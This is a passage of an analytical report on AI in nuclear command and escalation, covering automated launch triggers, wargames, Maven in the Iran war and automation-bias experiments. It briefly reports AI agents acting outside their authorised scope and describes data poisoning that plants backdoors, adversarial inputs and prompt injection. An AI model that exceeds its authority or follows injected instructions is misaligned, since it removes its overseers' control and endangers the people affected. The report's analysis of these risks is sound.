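| Blockade or limited incursion | 100 a year | 9.5% |

The blockade trigger would use up the half-point of spare risk in less than three weeks. To make it as safe as the trigger for nuclear explosions, the software would have to err only once in a million lookalikes. A state could therefore use much better AI and still end up with a more dangerous system, if it used the improvement to adopt a more ambitious trigger.

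A subtle trigger is also hard to announce. Kahn could state his rule of five nuclear explosions in a sentence, but a state could not do the same for the boundary that a neural network has learned between a blockade and a customs inspection. An enemy that doesn't know where that boundary is might stay well short of it, but might also cross it by accident, and the machine would then start a war that nobody had chosen to risk.

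### A claim that sounds possible

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that recent advances in AI make a state's claim to have automated nuclear launch more technically believable. These advances add little credibility to a claim about a Perimeter-style system, which was technically possible decades ago, but they add more to a claim about a system with a subtle trigger. In the 1980s, few people would have believed that a computer could recognise a limited incursion from scattered reports.

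In the earlier invasion example, the invader backed down once it thought there was a 4.8% chance that the machine existed. If progress in AI raised the invader's estimate from 3% to 6%, an announcement that would have failed before would now work. A bluffing government would benefit from this as much as one that had built the machine.

Governments may also believe that a rival is automating its decisions even if the rival has announced nothing. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one of them, two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences write that AI and other technologies could let the United States complete its nuclear decision process in 90 seconds or less, instead of the usual 15 to 30 minutes. Philip Reiner of the Institute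 for Security and Technology, an American think tank, responds that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to fire.

If Chinese leaders share those researchers' fears, American work on better warning could increase the pressure on China to speed up its own response. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state would probably also have less time and money to make its system reliable.

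### No nuclear wars to learn from

Software can learn what a missile launch looks like, but it has no real examples of how a nuclear exchange begins, because there has never been one. Geist and Lohn suggest that simulations, wargames and exercises might help. They also make the fair point that people have no experience of a nuclear exchange either.

People can partly make up for this with general knowledge, as Petrov did. A modern language model has some of this advantage, since its training data includes accounts of Petrov and it could reproduce his reasoning. But nobody can be sure it would apply that reasoning to a new alarm.

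Data from other wars may not help much. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no two wars are the same, and that records of fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide to present conflicts. It also warns that opposing military AI systems will probably first meet in a real confrontation, where nobody can predict how they will affect each other.

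Simulations also contain their designers' assumptions. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, bias in the Soviet VRYAN program's data contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer. A simulator built by officials who feared an American attack as much as VRYAN's users did would produce thousands of examples in which the enemy's exercises are cover for an attack, and software trained on them would learn to classify exercises that way.

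Testing has a similar problem. To be 95% confident that a system would wrongly fire in response to fewer than one in 10,000 false alarms, engineers would have to test it on about 30,000 realistic false alarms without a mistake. Almost all of those would have to be artificial, so the result would depend on how well the engineers had anticipated real false alarms.

### Ways to fool the machine

An enemy will also try to make the system fail. Geist and Lohn describe three methods: hacking, tampering with training data, and manipulating inputs.

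A hacker could change the data going into the system, the result it produces, or what reaches the display. Disconnecting the system from the internet helps but is not enough. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack that damaged an Iranian nuclear facility even though its computers were offline.

Tampering with training data teaches the system the wrong lesson before it enters service. An insider could replace some of the data, or an enemy could plant false examples in public sources. The enemy could also behave misleadingly for years. For example, it could move its missile launchers out of their bases every spring and bring them back a week later. Software trained on this record would learn that the movement is harmless, and one spring the enemy could use it to prepare an attack.

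The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* adds that poisoned data can install a backdoor, a hidden flaw that leaves the system working normally until it encounters a particular signal. Ordinary tests may therefore never reveal it.

An attacker can fool a system that is already trained by manipulating its inputs. Researchers have altered images in ways people can't see but that make software put them in whatever category the attacker wants. An enemy trying this on a nuclear system might arrange its forces in an unusual pattern or publish statements in a certain order. Geist and Lohn stress that the attacker doesn't need access to the system. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model follows them as though its owner had written them.

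The owner of a fixed trigger can read its rule and know what should set it off, although an enemy can still destroy its sensors or stay just below its threshold. A large neural network can give thousands of correct answers without its owner knowing why. If an attacker has altered the network, there may be no visible sign until it makes the wrong decision.

A third country might use these attacks to make the system fire and start a war between two rivals. An enemy planning a first strike would want to keep it from firing. Geist and Lohn imagine an enemy that thinks it has found a pattern of launches the AI will classify as safe. That enemy might attack even if it is wrong. The case for the machine was that it would reduce challenges, and it would reduce them less if enemies had this kind of confidence.

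Some governments would probably exploit such a weakness. Schwartz and Horowitz cite wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, government officials and academics. Many players who had found a cyber vulnerability in the enemy's NC3 used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

### A machine that listens to reason

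Advanced AI also creates a problem for the commitment argument. A crude trigger is frightening because it follows its rule regardless of the circumstances. Software that can tell a blockade from a customs inspection has to weigh the circumstances, and it may also weigh whether firing would benefit its owner. If it does, it will hold fire, as the rational leader in Schelling's argument would.

The enemy could also try to bargain with an AI system. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that nobody can reason with a computer, but this is much less true of a language model than of a seismometer. An invader could announce that its troops had crossed the border by mistake and would leave by morning, and the system would have to judge whether the claim was true.

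A government could try to avoid this by having the AI decide only whether the enemy had crossed the line, with a fixed rule that the missiles launch if it had. The consequences of firing would then play no part in the decision. But the enemy could still argue about the facts, for instance by insisting that its blockade was a safety inspection.

The owner might benefit from a machine that fires less often. Suppose a machine that takes circumstances into account fires after 45% of challenges, while the crude machine fires after 90%. An invader that is certain the machine exists is still deterred, because a 9% chance of punishment is enough. If the chance of a challenge stays at 10%, the overall chance of war falls from 9% to 4.5%, only one percentage point higher than under human control. But an enemy that expects this restraint may challenge more often. Once the chance of a challenge reaches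 about 18%, the owner is no better off than with the crude machine.

A deliberate invader gains nothing from a machine that holds fire only after a genuine accident. But if the machine holds fire whenever nuclear war would be a disaster, it will never fire, since it always would be, and an enemy that realises this can ignore the machine.

Rendall and colleagues note that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at most mental tasks, might help states make binding commitments, both to cooperate and to coerce. For these commitments to work, the other side would have to know what the system will do. As long as even its owners can't inspect its reasoning, a crude trigger is a more convincing commitment than the AI, but also more likely to start a war over a misunderstanding.

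### Agents that exceed their authority

During 2026, AI developers reported cases in which their agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had acted outside their authorised scope. Unlike a faulty seismometer, which may report an explosion that never happened, an agent may fail by looking for an unauthorised way to complete its task.

These reports do not show that a military launch system would behave the same way. A commercial agent may have internet access, general-purpose tools and a loosely defined goal, while a launch system could run on a closed network with only two possible outputs, which would give it far fewer ways to exceed its authority. Incident reports also show that a failure can happen, but not how often it would happen in a system built for another purpose.

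They do show that telling an AI system what it may do does not reliably limit what it does. Developers know their own models better than any defence ministry that buys them, so a ministry could not safely rely on stricter instructions. Developers can also stop a faulty agent, repair it and try again, which a government could not do once its system had launched a missile.

So far, the American military is concentrating its AI work outside the nuclear forces. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), say that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, although work on protecting NC3 from cyberattack continues. The separation may not last. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an American strategy to link command systems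 across the armed forces and use AI to help commanders interpret incoming information. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate NC3.

Military experience with AI in 2026 is harder to interpret. Agahi reports that American forces used it to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the war against Iran, which made targeting much faster. She warns against relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, and cites a strike on 28 February that killed more than 150 people at an elementary school in Minab. The strike shows flawed targeting, but it does not by itself show that the decisive mistake came from the software rather than the people using it.

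An agent could also cause a nuclear crisis without controlling any weapons. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution considers an autonomous system that attacks another country's nuclear command network. It might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control. The attacked country might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack, and the rival's leaders might not yet know what had happened.

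### Giving the enemy a copy

Geist and Lohn describe a possibility they call highly optimistic, in which a state shares the algorithm that advises it on escalation with its adversary. The adversary could run the program, describe a planned naval exercise and see whether the program would classify it as an attack. This could reveal a subtle trigger for escalation that the adversary couldn't otherwise see. They think sharing the algorithm might calm fears and make miscalculation "nearly impossible".

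A copy of the program would also show the adversary how far it could go. A government that knew the program would respond to 31 ships near a disputed island but not to 30 could send 30. Geist and Lohn recognise this danger, and they also recognise that the adversary might use its copy to find ways to fool the original.

They reply that a state should design the system to remain secure even if an enemy steals it, since assuming that nobody could would be reckless. This is an old principle in cryptography, where everyone can know how a cipher works as long as the key stays secret. The principle is harder to apply to software that recognises attacks, because such software has no obvious equivalent of a key. If the program misclassifies one attack plan in a million as harmless, an enemy has little chance of choosing that plan unless it has a copy of the program, which would let it test millions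 of plans on its own computers and use one that works.

Geist and Lohn proposed sharing a program that advises leaders, not one that launches missiles. A copy would reveal the advice but not whether the leader would follow it. A copy of a program that launches missiles would reveal much more, but the enemy would still have to trust that the missiles were running the same version. The owner would also have to share every update, or the enemy might plan around a launch threshold that had changed.

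In September 2026, American and Chinese leaders agreed to something far more limited, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue about the risks. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), these include no means of verification or enforcement, so neither government has to show the other any of its code.

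## Will fast conventional and cyber war hand escalation to machines first?

For decades, armed forces that would never let a computer launch a nuclear missile have let computers fire other weapons, because some attacks come too fast for a person to respond. A machine could therefore escalate a war long before any state automates its nuclear forces, in an exchange of fire that no leader had thought of as involving an escalation decision.

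### Defences that fire by themselves

A missile skimming the waves at the speed of sound might appear over a ship's radar horizon 25 kilometres away, leaving the crew a little over a minute to identify it and shoot it down. Many weapons arriving at once can also overwhelm an operator. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* recounts how 18 drones and seven cruise missiles overwhelmed Saudi Arabia's air defences in September 2019 and halved the country's output of crude oil. If 25 weapons arrived within a minute and an operator needed ten seconds to approve each shot, 19 would get through.

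Air and missile defences therefore divide the work between people and computers. In the American Patriot system, the computer tracks objects, classifies them and ranks them by threat. In one mode the operator decides whether to fire, and in the automatic mode the computer fires unless the operator stops it. The Phalanx gun, a warship's last defence against missiles, can find and shoot at targets without further orders once the crew switches it on. The crew makes its most important decisions beforehand, when it chooses the mode and what the computer may treat as a threat.

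In one of the Patriot failures of 2003, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet returning from a mission as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed the computer and fired, killing both airmen. But people also make such mistakes on their own. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's system showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members told their captain that it was descending. Defense One (2015) mentions this disaster while arguing for human control, on the grounds that a person can at least stop one tragedy from becoming a catastrophe.

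Shooting down a missile doesn't escalate a war much, and it may spare a leader from having to avenge a destroyed city. Attacking the launcher is more dangerous. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American plans for "left of launch" operations, which use air strikes, sabotage or cyberattacks to stop a missile before it takes off. The general in charge of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, has said such attacks will be a core part of it. A system that acts before a launch has to predict what the enemy is about to do, rather than react to something its sensors have seen.

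Cyber defence raises the same problem. Software that detects an intruder and disconnects the infected computers affects only its owner. If it instead attacks the computer the intrusion came from, it may hit an innocent third country, because intruders often work through machines they have taken over. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons exempts cyber weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the American think tank CSIS.

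### The flash-war argument

Defense One warns that autonomous weapons reacting to one another could start a "flash war", much as trading programs caused the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon American share prices plunged within minutes, then recovered most of their losses. According to the regulators' inquiry, an investment fund's program had started selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Prosecutors later blamed a London trader's fake orders as well.

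A similar spiral could start between two countries that both want to respond proportionately. Suppose each sets its drones to answer an attack with one of equal size, but each side's sensors overcount the incoming drones by 20%. The 20th reply would be about 38 times as large as the first attack. Leaders would have nearly three weeks to notice and stop the exchange if replies came once a day, but only 20 minutes if they came once a minute.

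The spiral depends on the rules for responding as well as the machines' speed. If each country responded with only 80% of what its sensors counted, each response would be 4% smaller than the last, and the fighting would die down no matter how fast the machines were.

The 2010 crash is good evidence that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted while each follows its own rule. It is weaker evidence about war, because contracts can change hands in milliseconds, but drones have to fly to their targets and ships run out of missiles. The argument therefore fits cyberattacks better than naval battles. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the crash, but the damage from a flash war would be much harder to undo.

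The crash ended after an automatic mechanism paused futures trading for five seconds. The market's operator could stop buyers and sellers together, but battlefields have no such circuit breakers, as Paul Scharre writes in an article republished by the think tank CNAS (2018). A country that paused alone might lose. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that unless something can halt the escalation on all sides, keeping humans involved may only delay it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, suggests that nuclear-armed states discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A state could install these without an agreement, but its enemy would have to trust that they existed.

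### From a drone swarm to a nuclear choice

Suppose the United States and China are fighting a limited war in the western Pacific.

1. Chinese drones approach an American destroyer. Its defences, in automatic mode, shoot them down, and software traces their control signals to a relay station on the Chinese coast.
2. A targeting program puts the station near the top of its list. An officer with 200 targets to approve that hour sees a military communications site and accepts the recommendation.
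3. The station also carries orders to a nuclear missile brigade, which the targeting database doesn't mention. An American missile destroys it.
4. In Beijing, the brigade stops answering. China's leaders cannot tell whether the Americans wanted to stop the drones or are preparing to destroy China's nuclear forces, so they order mobile launchers out of their bases.
5. American satellites detect the launchers moving, and a left-of-launch program reports that a nuclear attack is likely. The President has to decide whether to strike first.

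Human leaders make the nuclear choices in this example, and no state has automated a launch. But a machine decides to fire on the drones, and automation bias leads the officer in step 2 to leave much of the decision about the relay station to a machine. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagine a similar outcome. In their fictional history, American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange one morning in 2024, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons.

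Some of these steps are more plausible than others. The New Republic quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, warning that small data errors can have disproportionate effects once several AI models are connected. Recent conventional wars have also included attacks on nuclear-related sites. Kimball writes that India launched one during its 2025 war with Pakistan. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb sent drones against Russian airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that people selected the targets, while software could keep a drone on course if it lost radio contact.

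Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons, which suggests that leaders don't automatically treat such an attack as the start of a nuclear war. But Russia could still rely on its missiles and submarines after losing some bombers. Losing contact with a missile brigade during a crisis might frighten a government more.

Software could also prevent the misunderstanding. Politico reports a claim by Rhombus Power, an American company, that its system helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. According to The New Republic, about 25,000 of the 32,000 predictions the company's software made in 2023 were accurate, or 78%. That accuracy is too low for a President to rely on in step 5.

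### What happened in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications on one display. It can propose targets, rank them, and recommend which unit should attack and with which weapons. It can then review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

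CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The White House said they hit more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans would always make the final decision about what to shoot and when.

The daily totals can't show whether targets were reviewed carefully. A thousand targets a day means one every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working at the same time would have nearly half an hour for each, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how American forces were using Maven. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British think tank RUSI, told The National, in *AI at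 war in Iran* (2026), that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to produce targets quickly.

AI's role in the bombing of the school in Minab remains unclear. Klare writes that, in Central Command's preliminary assessment, American maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both accounts are consistent with outdated data entering a fast system without anyone checking it.

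Political leaders still made the decision to start the war, and AI Frontiers points out that nobody has linked that decision to AI. The attacks also killed Iran's supreme leader, a far more escalatory act than destroying a radar. The New Republic says AI helped make such killings possible, but does not suggest that a program decided to kill him.

Still, Maven could rank senior commanders, missile batteries and radar stations by strategic importance, and that ranking may not reflect how an enemy would react to losing them. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so American commanders could misjudge its reaction without risking nuclear retaliation. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, if one approved target in 1,000 had an unnoticed nuclear role, 13,000 strikes would hit 13 such targets.

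### American rules, and a fight over who sets them

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. All weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that American officials have deliberately left vague. Developers of an autonomous weapon need approval from senior officials unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive allows waivers and does not apply to the CIA.

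Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the American military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. It also finds the definitions unclear when applied to AI agents that propose plans to commanders. These agents are the software most likely to influence an escalation decision.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on.

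This followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, but American forces kept using Claude through Maven in Iran, as Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reports.

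Courts have since ruled for each side. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, a judge in California ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the Pentagon's worry that Claude might fail to perform a lawful mission when commanders needed it.

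The Pentagon's desire to control its software doesn't necessarily mean it wants to give up control over escalation. But if suppliers can't refuse a use, the limits on delegation depend more on the Pentagon's own rules and staff. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Congress's auditors reviewed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials they surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, but the office that manages education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

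The Pentagon is meanwhile trying to move faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a September memo that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay when they consider anti-drone systems and requires a signed explanation for every refusal. The memo does not change the rules for using those systems in operations. Two days later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still only a plan, with a target date of October 2027, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. But a memo issued two months after the announcement set nearer deadlines for the work, Vincent (2026) reports in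 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Choosing targets and choosing to escalate

If a president decides to destroy a country's air defences and leaves software to find the radars and choose which to hit, the president has still decided how far to escalate. AI Frontiers argues that armed forces need AI mainly to find small, moving targets in conventional war, whereas their nuclear targets are large and usually chosen in advance. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Secret projects might not appear among these requests, and the relay station example does not require a project for nuclear decisions.

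Commanders can also limit a machine before they switch it on. They might let a ship's computer shoot at incoming missiles but never at anything on land. They might confine a drone swarm to a set area and require a new order after 50 attacks. In the spiral of matching replies, somebody would then have to decide whether to continue. An enemy that learned the number could exploit the pause, so commanders under pressure may loosen the limit. Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement" in the war with Iran.

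Limits based on target type fail when a target matters for some other reason. The relay station was a permitted type of target, and neither the officer nor the program had information about its nuclear role. A list of protected sites would help, but the enemy has good reason to keep the most important ones secret.

Strikes can also add up to an escalation that nobody approved. American forces hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in Iran. Each might be reasonable by itself, but a nuclear-armed government losing its command posts at that rate could conclude it faced decapitation. To prevent this, somebody would have to watch the whole campaign and have the authority to slow it down.

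Circumstances can also change after launch. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive 20 minutes later, and if the drones search for them individually, they may be attacking something their commander never approved. A ceasefire would be a more serious change. Scharre, in an interview with Rodriguez, asks how anyone would end a war that machines were fighting at superhuman speed. A drone that has lost radio contact can't receive the order to stop, though its owner could program it to abandon its attack whenever the link fails. Commanders may be reluctant to do this, because an enemy could then defeat the whole swarm by jamming its radios.

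Even limits that work perfectly may not reassure the enemy, who can't see them. China's leaders would have had to guess why their missile brigade had stopped answering, even if the American targeting program had obeyed every instruction.

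## How do people decide in a crisis when machines advise or act for them?

Machines have advised leaders or fought for them in few real crises, and governments keep most of the details secret, so researchers study how people act in simulated ones. In some wargames, players command forces that can fight by themselves. In other experiments, researchers give people a machine's advice and record whether they take it.

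### Forces that fight by themselves

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports on a wargame about AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead author, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous systems. During the game, the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone much caring. She says "it was a different game" after the first humans died.

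To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. This is a conventional version of Schelling's burnt bridge, since an enemy facing a ship in automatic mode knows that no officer will hesitate. It suggests that people who have such machines may arrive at the commitment argument on their own, although these players were taking part in a deterrence game at RAND and may well have already read Schelling.

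The unintended escalation is weaker evidence. The weapons were imaginary, so their behaviour must have depended on the rules and judgement of the people running the game. Those people wanted to know whether faster decisions would lead to faster escalation. One game can show how such escalation might happen but not how likely it is, and RAND calls the study exploratory.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) gives a reason to expect less escalation. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing the planning staff at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory, and the team has 30 minutes to plan a response. The aircraft was a drone for four of the teams, while for the other three it carried a crew of four, all of whom died.

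None of the drone teams proposed a military strike. They preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. All three other teams proposed strikes, even though at least two of them worried about unwanted escalation. If aircraft type made no difference and three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes anyway, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg reports that survey experiments with military officers also supported the result.

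He also gives a real example. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

But planners only recommend a strike, and someone else must decide whether to order it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot. President Kennedy did not retaliate, though he was ready to bomb the missile sites if it happened again. He might still have waited even if Lin-Greenberg's teams had given him the same advice they gave their imaginary commander.

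The two wargames' findings are compatible. In both, people cared much more about deaths than about lost machines. But Lin-Greenberg's drones were remotely piloted, and his teams had half an hour to talk before anyone responded. In RAND's game, machines could respond before people had discussed anything. Uncrewed forces may therefore calm a crisis while people still choose each response, but autonomy could take away their chance to choose.

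Drones may also cause more crises. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* summarises Lin-Greenberg's argument that leaders who don't have to risk lives are more willing to start confrontations, so conflicts become more frequent but usually less intense. If losing a drone were a fifth as likely to lead to strikes as losing a crewed aircraft, but enemies shot down drones six times as often, there would be more strikes overall.

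### Players who chose a dead hand

The most direct evidence that people might automate nuclear retaliation comes from the cyberattack wargame mentioned earlier. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023) ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, online and in the United States, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. More than half the players had at least 15 years of professional experience.

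Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers randomly decided whether the team had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether the enemy had one to use against the team. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces.

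| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| A vulnerability only | 28% | None |
| Neither | 28% | None |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence in one's own cyber weapon is more dangerous than fear of the enemy's. The second scenario had at most 115 teams, so 9% is about ten teams at most. The gap between 21% and 11% could therefore easily be chance.

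Vulnerable teams were often more cautious about using nuclear weapons, because they doubted the weapons would work. But many looked for ways to guarantee retaliation if a cyberattack cut off their command system. Some pre-delegated authority to lower-level commanders, and others turned to automation. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would have announced that every nuclear site, including submarines, had autonomous authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

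These players wanted retaliation to work without the command system, and some wanted the enemy to know that it would, so that the threat was credible. Schneider and colleagues use "many" to cover both pre-delegation and automation, so the share of teams that wanted a machine to decide is uncertain.

The players also only had to write "dead hand" on a form, while a real cabinet would have to build the system, test it, persuade its generals and live with the result after the crisis. The threat was deliberately extreme, too, because players learned that the enemy's cyberattack would probably succeed and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness. A government with several independent ways to send a launch order would have less reason to automate.

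A team is also a poor stand-in for a single leader. One player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal", but an American president's advisers cannot overrule a launch order. Lin-Greenberg warns that low stakes and short timelines may make players take more risks than they would in a real crisis. The games could therefore either understate or overstate how readily a leader would escalate.

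The pressure to choose these plans came from a weakness in the command system. That weakness did not depend on advanced AI, but AI could make it worse. Schneider (2026) argues that highly centralised hubs for processing information or issuing commands can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Software that gathered all the warning data in one place would help a leader decide faster, but it could also let an enemy cut off that data by attacking a single target.

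### Taking a machine's advice

Most military AI only gives advice, so whether people keep control depends partly on how readily they accept that advice. They may accept it too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject it even when they have good reason to trust it, which is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both habits. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some learned that the adviser had been extensively tested, others that it was still being tested.

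Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little about AI showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. A senior official who has had one briefing on AI may therefore be more likely to accept bad advice from it than one who has had none.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age who had attended university. The last two rows of the table give percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

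| | Civilians, 2022 | Cadets, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that officers will approve any AI recommendation. Cadets also tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, while civilians tended to agree.

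Military training may not fully explain the difference. The civilians' practice scores were barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as algorithm aversion, which would mean that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That interpretation is probably too strong. The number of rounds is about what one would expect if Kahn and colleagues had counted every easier round with an AI adviser, including those in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it weren't showing aversion.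 If first answers were right as often as in practice, and half the advice was right, cadets accepted about half of the corrections and civilians about a fifth. On this rough estimate, cadets were better than civilians at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice.

What cadets were told about the adviser's testing influenced them more than whether it was an AI. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they thought the adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when they thought testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An officer who relies on a test certificate is relying partly on the judgement of whoever issued it.

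In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's answer against a guide. The harder rounds, in which one of the identifying features was completely hidden, are closer to a nuclear crisis, but the analysis of mistakes excludes them because nobody could have verified the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that cadets can catch an error when they have evidence to check the AI's answer against, but it doesn't show what they do when the AI is their only source.

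Better AI could make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose an early system is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of its recommendations lead to mistakes. A later system is wrong only 1% of the time, but its users have mostly stopped checking and catch 10% of the errors, so 0.9% of its recommendations lead to mistakes. The later system is safer in use, although its users contribute almost nothing. An armed force could therefore delegate more in practice and justify it with good safety figures, until an enemy found a way to make the system fail.

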